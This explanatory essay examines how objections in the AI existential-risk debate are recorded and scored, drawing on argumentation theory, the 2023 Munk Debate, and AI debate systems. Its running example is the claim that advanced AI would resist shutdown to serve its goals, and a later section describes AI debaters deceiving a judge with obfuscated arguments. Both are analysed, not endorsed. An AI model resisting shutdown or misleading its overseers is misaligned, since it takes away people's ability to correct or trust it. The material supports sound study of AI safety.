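# Unanswered objections in the AI safety debate and how they are tracked

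## What it takes for an objection to be answered

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. They have argued for decades in books, blogs, podcasts and public debates, and people on every side complain that their opponents never answered a particular objection. An objection is a reason against a specific claim, or against a step in the argument for it. Usually nobody can check the complaint, because nobody kept a list of the objections and replies. A few projects have tried to keep one. Some score debates, some publish objections with a reply beside each, and some make argument maps, which are diagrams or databases of claims linked by relations such as "supports" and "attacks". Each project needs a rule, stated or not, for what counts as an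 answer.

Suppose someone claims that an advanced AI system would resist shutdown, because staying on would help it achieve most of the goals it might have. A critic objects that engineers design AI systems, so the systems lack the drives that evolution gave animals, including the drive to survive. Five things could happen next.

1. The claimant never responds. The status of the objection is *no reply*.
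2. The claimant responds that many leading researchers worry about AI. That may be true, but it has nothing to do with whether a designed machine would want to survive. The claimant has *deflected* the objection: a reply exists, and it responds to something else.
3. The claimant responds that engineers train today's systems and do not write them line by line, so a system can pick up tendencies that nobody chose. This deals with the word "design". It leaves open whether a drive to survive would be among those tendencies, so the objection is only *partly answered*.
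4. The claimant responds that the argument never relied on drives. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, since it can do nothing for the goal once it is off. Now the objection is *answered*: the reply engages the point and gives a reason against it.
5. The claimant accepts the point and withdraws the claim, or cuts it down to systems that somebody has deliberately trained to protect themselves. The objection is *conceded*.

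These are working labels without sharp boundaries. Researchers who study evasive answers use finer scales, as do those who grade authors' rebuttals to peer reviewers. Reframing, which means restating the claim or the question in different terms, is especially hard to classify. The reply about goals is a reframing. A sympathetic reader will say that it clarifies what the claim always meant, while the critic may feel that the claimant has switched arguments and dodged the objection to the original one.

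Disputes about unanswered objections often confuse three questions: whether anyone replied, whether the reply engaged the objection, and whether the reply was right. In principle, a search can settle whether anyone replied. Someone has to read both texts to judge whether the reply engaged the objection. Deciding whether the reply was right means settling the original dispute, and the labels don't record that. An answered objection may still be a good one, because the answer may be wrong, and a deflecting reply may consist entirely of true sentences. Even a concession proves little about whether the objection was right, since people sometimes give up positions they could have defended.

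### Who owes an answer

The idea of keeping a public, turn-by-turn account of an argument goes back at least to the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose 1970 book *Fallacies* treated arguments as dialogues with rules. Notes on the book from McMaster University describe his "commitment stores", which hold each speaker's commitments as they change from one turn to the next. In *Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on Hamblin, Walton and Johnson (2011) explain that a commitment is a proposition someone has gone on record as accepting. Each move can add propositions to a speaker's store or remove them. Because the commitments are public, someone tracking objections can see a concession as a change in the store, without guessing at private beliefs.

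A store shows what each party has accepted, but not who has to speak next. The literature uses the burden of proof to settle that. *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) defines it as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. The familiar default is "He who asserts must prove", but it works differently in two kinds of exchange that Walton distinguishes. In a dispute, the parties defend contradictory theses, so both carry a burden. In a weaker kind of opposition, one party defends a thesis and the other merely doubts it, so the whole burden falls on the defender. A sceptic about AI risk who says "Advanced AI will not be dangerous" is asserting a thesis and needs to support it, while one who says "You have not shown that it will be" is only expressing doubt. Sceptics move between the two positions, often within a paragraph, and so do their opponents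 when they talk about the sceptics' optimism.

Walton also allows special presumptions to shift the burden of proof. A physician in an emergency should presume that the patient is in danger, and a person who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should presume that it is. People worried about AI can appeal to this principle and say that the builders must prove safety. Their critics can appeal to the default and say that whoever predicts catastrophe must prove it. Courts settle who has the burden through rules of evidence that both sides know before the trial. Two bloggers have no such rules, and they may be arguing partly about who has the burden.

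The burden also moves during an exchange. Douglas Walton returned to the subject with David Godden in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* (2005), which studies common patterns of argument that hold only provisionally, each with a set of critical questions that probe its weak points. One pattern is practical reasoning: I have a goal, a certain action is necessary for it, so I should take that action. The shutdown claim fits this pattern if the machine is the one doing the reasoning, and the critical questions then make a decent list of objections to the claim. Is there another way to reach the goal, such as leaving the work to a copy? Is avoiding shutdown the best option? Can the system prevent its own shutdown at all? Would resisting have side effects that hurt the goal? Does the system have other goals, such as obeying its operators, that conflict with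 resisting?

Asking one of these questions defeats the argument until its proponent gives a satisfactory answer. Even a perfunctory answer, such as "I can't think of an alternative, can you?", is enough to restore the argument, and the questioner must then show that the answer fails. Walton and Godden add that a question can be a request for more detail or an objection in disguise, and an objection in disguise brings its own burden of proof. A critic who asks whether designers could pick safer goals has therefore done less than one who names the goals and explains why they would work. An objection's status can also change over time, from unanswered to answered, and back to unanswered once the critic shows what was wrong with the answer.

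The Canadian philosopher Ralph Johnson has come closest to saying that an arguer must respond to every objection. He divides an argument into a core of premises and conclusion and a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer deals with standard objections and rival positions. Johnson first made this tier part of the definition of an argument. According to notes on his work from McMaster University, he softened this in 2002 to the claim that a paradigm case of an argument has one. The tier matters because the arguer hopes to persuade people rationally, and an audience that knows of a serious objection is right to withhold agreement until it hears the reply.

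Johnson (2001), in *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations*, turned this into a policy. The arguer has a *prima facie* duty, one that other considerations can override, to respond to everything directed at the argument. The duty binds only those who want to stay in the discussion, and it is proportional to the situation. Nobody has to do the impossible or answer an objection they could not be expected to know about. The philosopher John Searle told Johnson in an e-mail that if he responded to everyone who objected to his views he "would have time for nothing else", and Martin Luther King wrote much the same about his own mail. Johnson advises people in that position to start with whatever could do the argument most damage, rather than with the easy or interesting objections. Extended critiques that try to expose the argument's main faults come first, then specific criticisms with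 reasons behind them, then bare objections, and then rival positions. Johnson leaves open how to tell which criticism is the most damaging, and people in the AI debate disagree about exactly this.

Johnson's critics think he asks too much. Aikin (2018) reviews their main complaints in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*. Jonathan Adler held that the duty would burden arguers too heavily, and that they may dismiss an objection without explanation if they have good reason to think it fails. Amy Ohler thought it irrational to spend effort on criticism one knows to be misguided. Trudy Govier saw a regress: if every reply is itself an argument, it needs its own replies to objections, without end. Aikin replies that this is the old regress of justification from the theory of knowledge, so any solution that works there should also work here.

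His answer to Adler and Ohler is more useful for keeping records. An expert may have known about a worry for years and have sound reasons to set it aside. To the expert, going through it again is a waste of time. The person raising it sees someone refusing to discuss a serious objection, which looks like dogmatism. The expert's argument may be good and still give this person no reason they can recognise as good. I think most readers will agree that both perceptions are accurate, and a bare entry of "no reply" fits both.

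### Silence as evidence

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg makes a respectable case for reading something into silence. He argues that conversation is cooperative, and that a listener who rejects a claim but keeps quiet risks misleading everyone else. In the 2020 version of his view, as summarised in *Conversational silence reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024), people in a conversation may assume by default that someone who stayed silent has not rejected what they heard. Defeating conditions, such as oppression or preoccupation, cancel the assumption.

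Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, criticizes an earlier version of Goldberg's view, arguing that its supposed exceptions are common in everyday life. People may stay silent to save their objections for the disputes that matter, because those who object to everything soon find that nobody listens. They may also have less power than the speaker, come from a culture or have a temperament that discourages open dissent, or be tired, busy or worried about a sick relative. These reasons vary enormously and are mostly invisible from outside; Lackey remarks that she hardly knows when members of her own family are preoccupied. Together, the variety and invisibility of the reasons prevent an observer from telling when the default applies.

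Lackey and Goldberg discuss listeners in a conversation, but most of the argument about AI does not happen in conversation. When someone posts a critique, the person criticised may not have seen it, may have no time to reply, or may believe that a chapter published three years earlier already dealt with it. Goldberg's view exempts exchanges that are not cooperative conversations, so even the theory most favourable to treating silence as acceptance offers little support for doing so here. People also draw two different conclusions from silence: that the claimant accepts the objection, and that the claimant has no answer to it. The second could be true of someone who rejects the objection completely.

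Silence is still some evidence that a claimant has no good answer. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that many textbook arguments from a lack of evidence are legitimate but weak inductive arguments. How weak they are depends on how likely the silence would be if the claimant did have an answer. Suppose a claimant is at first judged equally likely to have a good answer or none, and that a claimant with none always stays silent. If claimants who have an answer give it one time in ten, silence raises the probability that there is no answer from 50% to about 53%. If they would give it nineteen times in twenty, as a speaker might on stage with time left, silence raises the probability to about 95%.

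Econlib's *Silent Signals* (2006) offers the rule of thumb that silence is informative if people who know the answer are, on average, better off speaking and people who don't are better off silent. A blank space under an exam question therefore suggests ignorance, while a mathematics paper that doesn't mention Tolstoy is no evidence of whether the student has read him. Similarly, a prominent researcher's silence is weaker evidence that they have no answer when they ignore an anonymous comment than when they ignore a long critique by a well-known colleague after promising a response.

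Whoever keeps a record of objections can make silence more informative by asking for a reply. According to Wikipedia's page on silence and consensus, editors who want to treat a colleague's silence as consent should first notify the colleague and warn that they will read further silence as agreement. The colleague may still lack time to reply, but is no longer unaware. Johnson mentions another complication, from the Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, which is that a person need not defend a position again to a critic who has already heard the defence, if nothing has changed since. The record has to include the earlier answer, because showing only the latest exchange will make such a person look evasive.

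### Dung's theory and the shutdown example

Once a record holds more than a few objections, with replies to them and replies to the replies, it is hard to see by eye which arguments still stand. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung worked out a way to calculate this in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). His method formalizes the saying that the one who has the last word laughs best, and it considers only which arguments attack which others.

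- An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR is the list of who attacks whom.
- A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- An argument X is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. In plain words, S defends X.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.
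- F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, that is, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

With finitely many arguments, an easy way to find the grounded extension is to start from the empty set and apply F repeatedly until nothing changes. The first application gives every argument that nothing attacks, the next adds whatever those arguments defend, and so on. The result is cautious. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the grounded extension contains neither. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that no larger admissible set contains. In this case there are two, each containing one of the two arguments.

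Take the shutdown dispute again, with letters.

A: advanced AI will resist shutdown, because most goals are served by staying on.

B, which attacks A: AI is designed and lacks evolved drives.

C, which attacks B: the argument needs only goals, not drives.

Nothing attacks C, so F(∅) = {C}. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so C defends A and F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again adds nothing, so A and C are accepted and B is rejected.

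Now someone attacks C with D, the argument that designers can choose goals that do not favour staying on. Nothing attacks D, so F(∅) = {D}. D defends B against C, so the next step gives {B, D}. The calculation stops there because nothing in that set attacks B, and so nothing defends A. B and D are accepted, and A no longer is, although no one has added a new argument about A itself.

In the technical sense used here, an argument "stands" when every recorded argument against it has met a counterattack. Dstl's *Dung framework*, a short guide to the theory, notes that argumentation is about consistency rather than truth. A false argument can therefore stand if nobody has attacked it well, or at all.

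The verdict therefore depends on whether the record is complete. Someone could answer D with another argument, E: nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system ends up with the goals its designers chose. E defeats D, which restores C, which defeats B, so A stands again. Anyone who stops recording the debate at D will report that the shutdown claim has failed, even though it survives once E is included. The essay *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* shows the same effect in a real dispute over the philosopher David Chalmers's premise that AI somewhat smarter than people would lead to AI far smarter still. When the premise and the objections to it attack each other, the calculation gives two extensions and no winner. When Chalmers's replies to the objections are added, the premise wins. It loses when one of those replies is attacked by the "complexity brake", roughly the idea that progress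 slows as the problem gets more complicated. If that reply also attacks the complexity brake, the result is again a tie.

Dung's method treats an argument as safe if nothing attacks it. Whether that inference is a good one depends on the setting. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) describes a formal dialogue over a small university database, in which a proponent defends the claim that someone named Victor is a researcher and an opponent concedes when it has no argument left. The concession is justified because the database holds every fact the opponent could have used and the opponent makes every challenge it can. No such database exists for the future of AI, so an objection may be missing from the record because nobody has thought of it, or because the person compiling the record missed the blog post that raised it.

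The arrows are the other weak point, because the calculation takes each recorded attack as given and at least one in the example is doubtful. C is the statement that the shutdown argument needs goals, not drives. D is the statement that those goals need not favour staying on, which is compatible with C and if anything presupposes it. So D looks much more like an attack on A than on C. C's attack on B is also doubtful, because C is compatible with AI lacking evolved drives and implies only that this doesn't matter. A careful mapmaker might conclude that B is true but never attacked A, and remove the arrows from B to A and from C to B. The same four sentences then give three different results, depending on how the arrows are drawn.

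| Attacks on record | Stand | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| D attacks C, C attacks B, B attacks A | B, D | A, C |
| D attacks A, C attacks B, B attacks A | C, D | A, B |
| D attacks A only | B, C, D | A |

A is defeated in all three rows, so a reader who cares only about the shutdown claim might not notice the difference, but the critic who raised B certainly would. In the top row, B, the objection about evolved drives, survives and helps defeat A. In the middle row, C has answered B. In the bottom row, B is true but irrelevant, and the framework still counts it as standing. Calculation can't determine which row applies. Someone has to read D and decide what it is an objection to. Where an objection is only partly answered, that person also has to decide whether the reply is enough to draw an arrow, since Dung's attacks do not come in degrees.

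## The 2023 Munk Debate and the scoring of dropped arguments

Speakers in a live debate hear each other's objections and get a turn to reply, which rules out many innocent explanations for silence, such as never having seen a critique. On 22 June 2023 the Canadian series Munk Debates filled Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto for a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks.

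Each speaker had six minutes to open and about three for a rebuttal, followed by some forty minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-written summary of the recording, gives the arguments in order. Tegmark began by arguing that as technology grows more powerful, a single mistake can do more damage. People can learn by trial and error with weaker inventions, he said, but not with machines smarter than themselves. Such machines might pursue goals that conflict with ours or obey somebody malicious. They might also outcompete people, so that companies, armies and governments hand over decisions because their rivals have done so. Bengio argued that the brain is a machine, so nothing in science prevents another machine from matching it, perhaps within a few years or decades. A machine that acquired a goal of self-preservation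 could then take control of our future.

LeCun agreed that today's systems are hard to control and proposed a different design, "objective-driven AI", which acts only to meet set objectives within built-in safety constraints. He expected this to take hard engineering, as reliable turbojets did. Mitchell thought the fear of extinction was speculation without scientific evidence. She said that a machine that outsmarted people in every respect would have the common sense to understand their requests, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation and lost jobs.

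### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, since the side that gains votes wins. Karl von Wendt, a writer who shares Bengio's and Tegmark's concern, points out in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that nobody knows how many people answered the email, so the shift could be noise. A reader copied the organisers' full tally, 64% to 36%, into the comments under his post. The blog Global Nerdy credits the winners with four points, probably because of rounding.

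Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, which confuses the net swing with the share of people who switched sides. If one person in ten on each side had switched, support would have fallen from 67% to 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 33 = 63.6%, which rounds to the reported 64%. A tenth of the audience would have changed their minds, and the two teams would have been equally persuasive. LeCun and Mitchell would have gained votes only because they had twice as many opponents to win over.

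Commentators mostly thought their own side argued better. Von Wendt, who admits to heavy bias, thought LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments but came across well, because everybody already knows the claim that people have always feared new technology. One commenter under the post thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points and Tegmark used straw men, but still moved towards Bengio's position, mostly because the other side had offered nothing new. On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster objected that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction.

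### Flow sheets

Competitive debaters have a way to check complaints like that one. A judge or debater divides a large sheet of paper, called the flow, into columns, one for each speech, and lists the arguments of the first speech down the first column. Each response goes in the next column, beside the argument it responds to, so anyone can follow an argument from its first appearance to the last response. If the other side had a turn to respond and the cell beside the argument is blank, they dropped the argument.

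By convention, a judge treats a dropped argument as granted for the rest of the round, even if the judge thinks it is false. The side that made it usually has to bring it up again and explain why it matters. Many judges give no credit to a bare assertion, dropped or not, and ignore new arguments in the last speech because nobody can reply to them.

Under this convention, an argument that gets no reply counts as conceded. That would be unfair outside a tournament, because silence is ambiguous, but competitors know the rule before they start and can plan around it. The judge also doesn't have to decide whether the argument was any good. The four speakers in Toronto had not agreed to this rule, so a flow of their debate can show where a reply seems to be missing, but it can't be used to award points.

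### Four exchanges on a flow sheet

The table is a flow sheet of four exchanges from the debate, based on Video Highlight's summary. The summary often omits speakers' names, so some names in the table are inferred from the speaking order. Because the summary is also compressed, a blank cell means only that an argument appears to have been dropped, and confirming this would require checking the recording.

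| Openings | Rebuttals | Open discussion | Apparent status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark: someone could give a powerful open-source AI a murderous goal | Tegmark asks LeCun how he would prevent this | LeCun: good people will be more numerous and have more powerful AI | Answered late |
| Mitchell: a machine smarter than people would understand what they want | | Speaker for the motion: greater intelligence won't make a machine care about people | Answered, perhaps by accident |
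| Mitchell: talk of extinction distracts from present harms | | Opponents of the motion repeat the point | No direct reply |
| LeCun: a better design will make AI safe | Bengio: to propose a solution is to admit a problem | | No reply from LeCun |

Whether Tegmark's question about malicious use counts as dropped depends on when the judge stops taking notes. LeCun spent his rebuttal on turbojets and on the idea of building a machine as smart as a mouse and testing it before building a smarter one. A judge who stopped there would have recorded the question as dropped. LeCun answered it later, in the open discussion, and Tegmark's side disputed his answer, arguing that somebody is likely to misuse the technology once it is available.

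Whether Mitchell's point about common sense counts as dropped depends on whether the judge records a later reply in her row of the flow. Another commenter on von Wendt's post regretted that Bengio and Tegmark never told Mitchell that an AI could understand our goals perfectly and not care about them. In the summary, however, a speaker for the motion made a similar argument, calling it naive to expect that smarter machines would care about us and adding that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. The commenter may have missed this reply because it came later and the speaker did not tie it to Mitchell's point.

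Bengio and Tegmark seem to have dropped Mitchell's argument about distraction, as the same commenter also noticed. The closest thing to a reply in the summary is a remark that regulation should deal with immediate risks as well as larger ones. A strict judge would grant Mitchell the point, but it would not help her much, because a threat can be real and still distract people from other problems. Researchers have since studied whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, but the answer has no bearing on the motion.

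LeCun's apparent failure to answer Bengio's objection is more damaging. Bengio objected that a plan to make AI safe presupposes that AI without the plan might be dangerous. Someone later observed that the motion concerned existential threats, not problems in general. That answer works better for Mitchell, who thought dangerous machines were nowhere in sight, than for LeCun. By von Wendt's account, LeCun accepted that AI smarter than people was coming and could be dangerous, and relied on nobody being stupid enough to build an unsafe one.

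### Two cases against one motion

LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team but argued different cases. In von Wendt's table of their positions, LeCun thinks superhuman AI is possible in the foreseeable future and Mitchell doesn't. On malicious use, LeCun expects the defenders' superior AI to win, while Mitchell denies that AI would make existing threats much worse. On goals, he wants engineers to build in obedience, while she expects a truly intelligent machine to grasp what people mean. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* (2023) classes LeCun as a "booster", who fears that panic will hold back a valuable technology, and Mitchell as a "realist", who worries about the harm AI is doing now. The essay's author found both of them strong but had trouble fitting their arguments together.

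One speaker in Toronto compared the situation to a boat drifting towards a possible waterfall. Bengio worries about the waterfall and Mitchell doubts that it exists. A third view, which matches LeCun's, is that the crew will find a solution when they get closer.

A team can consistently oppose a motion for two incompatible reasons, since the motion fails if either is correct. Someone who gives Mitchell's view a 40% chance of being right and LeCun's another 40% should be 80% confident that there is no existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark therefore had to answer both. But the dropped-argument rule causes problems when a judge applies it to a team. If Bengio had said nothing about Mitchell's claim that superhuman AI is far off, the judge would have had to credit her team with it, even though LeCun had rejected it on stage.

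Even a careful record of who claimed what can contain errors. Von Wendt's table at first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in the comments that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Anyone objecting to the original entry would have been disputing a claim he had not made.

### TreeDebater and model judges

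Software can also keep a flow. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces TreeDebater, a system that uses language models to write debate speeches. It keeps a "debate flow tree" for each side. Each node holds a claim, the arguments for it, a count of how often speakers have returned to it, and a state, either "proposed" or "attacked". After each speech, the system sorts the speaker's actions into four kinds and updates the tree.

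- For a new claim, it adds a node in the state "proposed".
- When a speaker reinforces a claim, it finds the existing node and adds the new argument to it.
- When a speaker attacks a claim, or rebuts an attack, it changes the target's state to "attacked" and adds the speaker's point below the target as a new node, in the state "proposed".

The system finds the right node by converting claims into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picking the closest match if the similarity is at least 0.8 (the maximum is 1).

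In the exchange between LeCun and Bengio, LeCun's claim about a safe design enters as "proposed". Bengio's objection changes the claim to "attacked" and goes below it as "proposed". LeCun doesn't reply, so nothing goes below Bengio's objection, which marks it as unanswered in this notation. If LeCun had replied, Bengio's objection would have become "attacked" too, but LeCun's claim would have stayed "attacked" because the procedure never changes a state back. To find out whether a claim survived, a reader has to work up from the bottom of the branch, as in Dung's theory.

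The tree can't distinguish an answer from a deflection either. Any point that the system files as an attack, however weak or irrelevant, changes the target's state. Wang and colleagues' instructions for writing speeches describe a third state, "solved", for points that the debate has resolved. But their update procedure has no step that assigns it, so the system has no rule for deciding whether a point has been resolved, which is the hardest judgement in this kind of tracking.

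TreeDebater also prepares "rehearsal trees" before the debate, which contain replies that the opponent might make. It scores an argument x by looking k replies ahead:

f_k(x) = f_0(x) − γ · max f_{k−1}(y)

Here f_0(x) is a first estimate of the argument's impact, y ranges over the possible replies to x, and γ is a discount for the chance that the exchange stops there. Suppose an argument starts at 0.8, its best reply at 0.6, and γ is 0.5. With a lookahead of one reply, the argument is worth 0.8 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5. If the best answer to that reply is also worth 0.6, the reply falls to 0.3 and the original argument recovers to 0.65. This score depends on the best reply available, whether or not the opponent thinks of it, so it comes closer than a blank cell to what an outsider wants to know. The estimates are rough, though. They come from two small models that sorted arguments into three grades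 of impact and agreed with human raters 67% of the time for supporting arguments and 72% for rebuttals.

People judged TreeDebater's debates, but in other experiments the judges are language models, and their criteria include the convention about dropped arguments. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates between ten language models, with six AI judges. They told the debaters that the judge would require a response to every major opposing argument, that "Dropped arguments are considered conceded", and that a late reply to an early argument would count for less. In the rebuttal round, each model had to quote the exact claim it was answering, which makes it harder to answer an easier one instead. Under the rule on late replies, a judge would give less weight to LeCun's answer on malicious use if he had given it only in his closing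 statement.

The rules did not help the debaters see who was winning. The models, all from early 2025 or before, put their own chance of winning at 73% on average after writing their opening speeches but before seeing their opponents' arguments. By the last round, the average had risen to 83%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended by putting their own chance above 75%.

### Why speakers drop arguments

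A speaker may drop an argument because there is no time to answer it. Wang and colleagues assume a speaking rate of 130 words a minute. At that rate, each Munk debater had about 390 words of rebuttal to answer about 1,560 words of opening statements from the two opponents and to defend a partner, which was too few to reply to every argument.

Good debaters also drop arguments on purpose. Wang and colleagues compared rebuttal speeches and found that human experts did not reply to every point in the previous speech. The experts reminded the audience of their own earlier claims and steered the debate toward issues that favored them. The debating system TreeDebater did something similar, and its instructions allow it to ignore less important points. The older system it competed against kept attacking whatever its opponent had just said, and won fewer votes. One listener gave a TreeDebater rebuttal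 two out of five for "Picking apart every detail of the other side's argument." An audience may therefore mark a speaker down for answering every objection, even though those answers would count in the speaker's favor in a record of objections.

A dropped argument looks the same on the sheet whether the debater had no answer or thought the objection was too weak to spend forty seconds on. In either case, the debater has good reason to change the subject.

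### Obfuscated arguments

Research on training AI by debate found a problem that even unlimited time would not solve. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could argue in front of a human judge, who would reward the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way this could fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem and had seen in experiments with human debaters.

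A dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with a long argument in which every step looks plausible. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can truthfully say that there is a mistake somewhere, but the judge learns little from that, because anyone could say the same of a long argument that was sound. If the argument has 200 steps, one of them faulty, and the honest debater has time to check ten chosen at random, they will find the fault one time in twenty. Otherwise, no refutation will appear on the flow sheet, and a judge who follows the convention will accept the false conclusion.

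Someone who sincerely believes a long and faulty argument puts critics in the same position as someone who makes it dishonestly. A better format helps under some conditions. Prasad and Nguyen cite 2023 work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who showed that an honest debater can beat an opponent with more computing power if the debate has the right structure. Public debates with six-minute openings and exchanges of blog posts lack that structure.

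### What an audience vote measures

A flow sheet tracks arguments, while a vote measures how many people a debate persuaded, which depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Wang and colleagues saw this when they had two systems debate each motion twice, swapping sides in between. With the stronger of their two underlying language models, the same side won both debates on four of the seven motions, even though a different system argued for it each time. The sample was small, with only three listeners per debate, but on those four motions the vote was poor evidence of who had debated better.

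*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows in more detail how an audience changed its mind. It reports a survey of people at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and the study, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. About 13 minutes of audience questions followed.

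Around 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if its development goes largely unimpeded. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one range, from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares matched each person's two answers and found that 29 people went up, 6 went down and 54 didn't change. The published Munk totals don't allow this kind of count.

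The audience was far from typical, even before the talk. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, but without assuming unimpeded development, the median answer was 5%. Nobody at Harvard argued the opposing case at equal length, and no comparison group heard a different speaker. Some people may also have given higher answers because they felt the occasion called for them. The result shows that an hour with a committed advocate and a questioner can move a sympathetic audience further in the advocate's direction, but not that he answered the counterarguments.

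Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but warn that two people are weak evidence. The survey had no question about what changed people's minds, or which of Kestin's objections respondents thought Soares had answered.

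## Large argument maps, from "Can Computers Think?" to the Society Library

People have argued in print for decades over whether machines can think, and maps of the argument have existed since 1998. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) started the modern version of the debate in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, which gives nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine and his replies to them.

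Turing began by replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He asked instead whether a computer could do well in the imitation game, where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He admitted that opinions would differ about whether the new question was a fair substitute.

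| Objection | Turing's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Only beings with immortal souls can think | An all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine | Answered |
| Thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible | The argument is too flimsy to refute, and consolation would be more appropriate | No reply, by choice |
| Gödel's theorem and similar results limit what machines can do | Nobody has proved that people are free of such limits | Answered |
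| A machine would have no feelings behind its words | By that standard nobody could know that other people think | Answered |
| A machine will never be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, and so on | People are generalising from the crude machines they have seen | Partly answered |
| A machine can do only what we order it to do | Machines often surprise the people who use them | Partly answered |
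| The nervous system is continuous and a digital computer is not | The interrogator could not exploit the difference | Answered, if the game is a fair test |
| No set of rules covers everything people do, so people are not machines | People may have no complete rulebook and still obey laws of nature | Answered |
| Some people are telepathic | Put the players in a "telepathy-proof room" | Conceded, with a stricter test |

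The telepathy objection in the last row looks odd now, but Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming and called the objection "quite a strong one". A telepathic player might guess the suit of 130 cards out of 400, while a machine guessing at random would get about 100, so the interrogator could tell them apart. The objection has since lost its force because few scientists accept the evidence, and nobody had to find a better reply. None of the usual labels covers an objection that loses its force this way.

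The only objection Turing declined to answer was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful. It deserves little reply as an argument that machines can't think, because dreadful things do happen. The AI risk debate is now roughly about whether thinking machines would be dreadful, but that question doesn't fit in a list built around "Can machines think?"

Turing also chose the wording of the objections he answered. He feared that in restating the argument about rules he would "hardly do it justice", and he doubted that others put it quite as he did. Anyone who writes both sides of a debate has this problem, even if they are honest.

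### Robert Horn's seven posters

Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*, Horn (1998) imagined Turing coming back from the dead to find out whether he had been right. Nearly 400 scholars had joined the debate by then, and Turing wanted to know where it stood but had no time to read their work.

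Robert Horn, a political scientist at Stanford, had led a small team that tried to make this possible. Yoshimi (2004), a philosopher on the team, recalls in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* that they worked from 1992 to 1997, read more than 400 articles and books, and extracted 801 arguments by over 380 authors. They sorted the arguments into 77 regions, such as "Can computers be creative?", and printed the result on seven posters, each three feet by four.

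Each box on a poster summarises one argument and names its author. An arrow labelled "supported by", "disputed by" or "interpreted as" connects it to the next box. The team used "interpreted as" when someone had distinctly recast an earlier claim, so they could mark a reframing without classing it as an answer or an evasion. Another label, "anticipated by", marks an objection that an author raised in order to answer it, as Turing did nine times. One whole poster covers whether Turing's game can show that a computer thinks.

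"Disputed by" was a loose category on the posters, but Yoshimi later defined it. One argument disputes another if its conclusion negates a statement in the other, it is relevant to the other, and its author meant it as a challenge. To check relevance, the mapmaker turns the claim under attack into a question and sees whether the reply tries to answer it. Suppose someone argues that computers can think if they pass the Turing test, and a critic replies that they can't think because they can't be creative. The question is whether computers that pass the test can think. The critic contradicts the conclusion without addressing that question, so the reply belongs elsewhere on the map.

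This is a usable test for deflection, and the debating system TreeDebater had no such test. A person still has to apply it, and Yoshimi admits that the mapmaker's own interpretation shows most in judgments of relevance.

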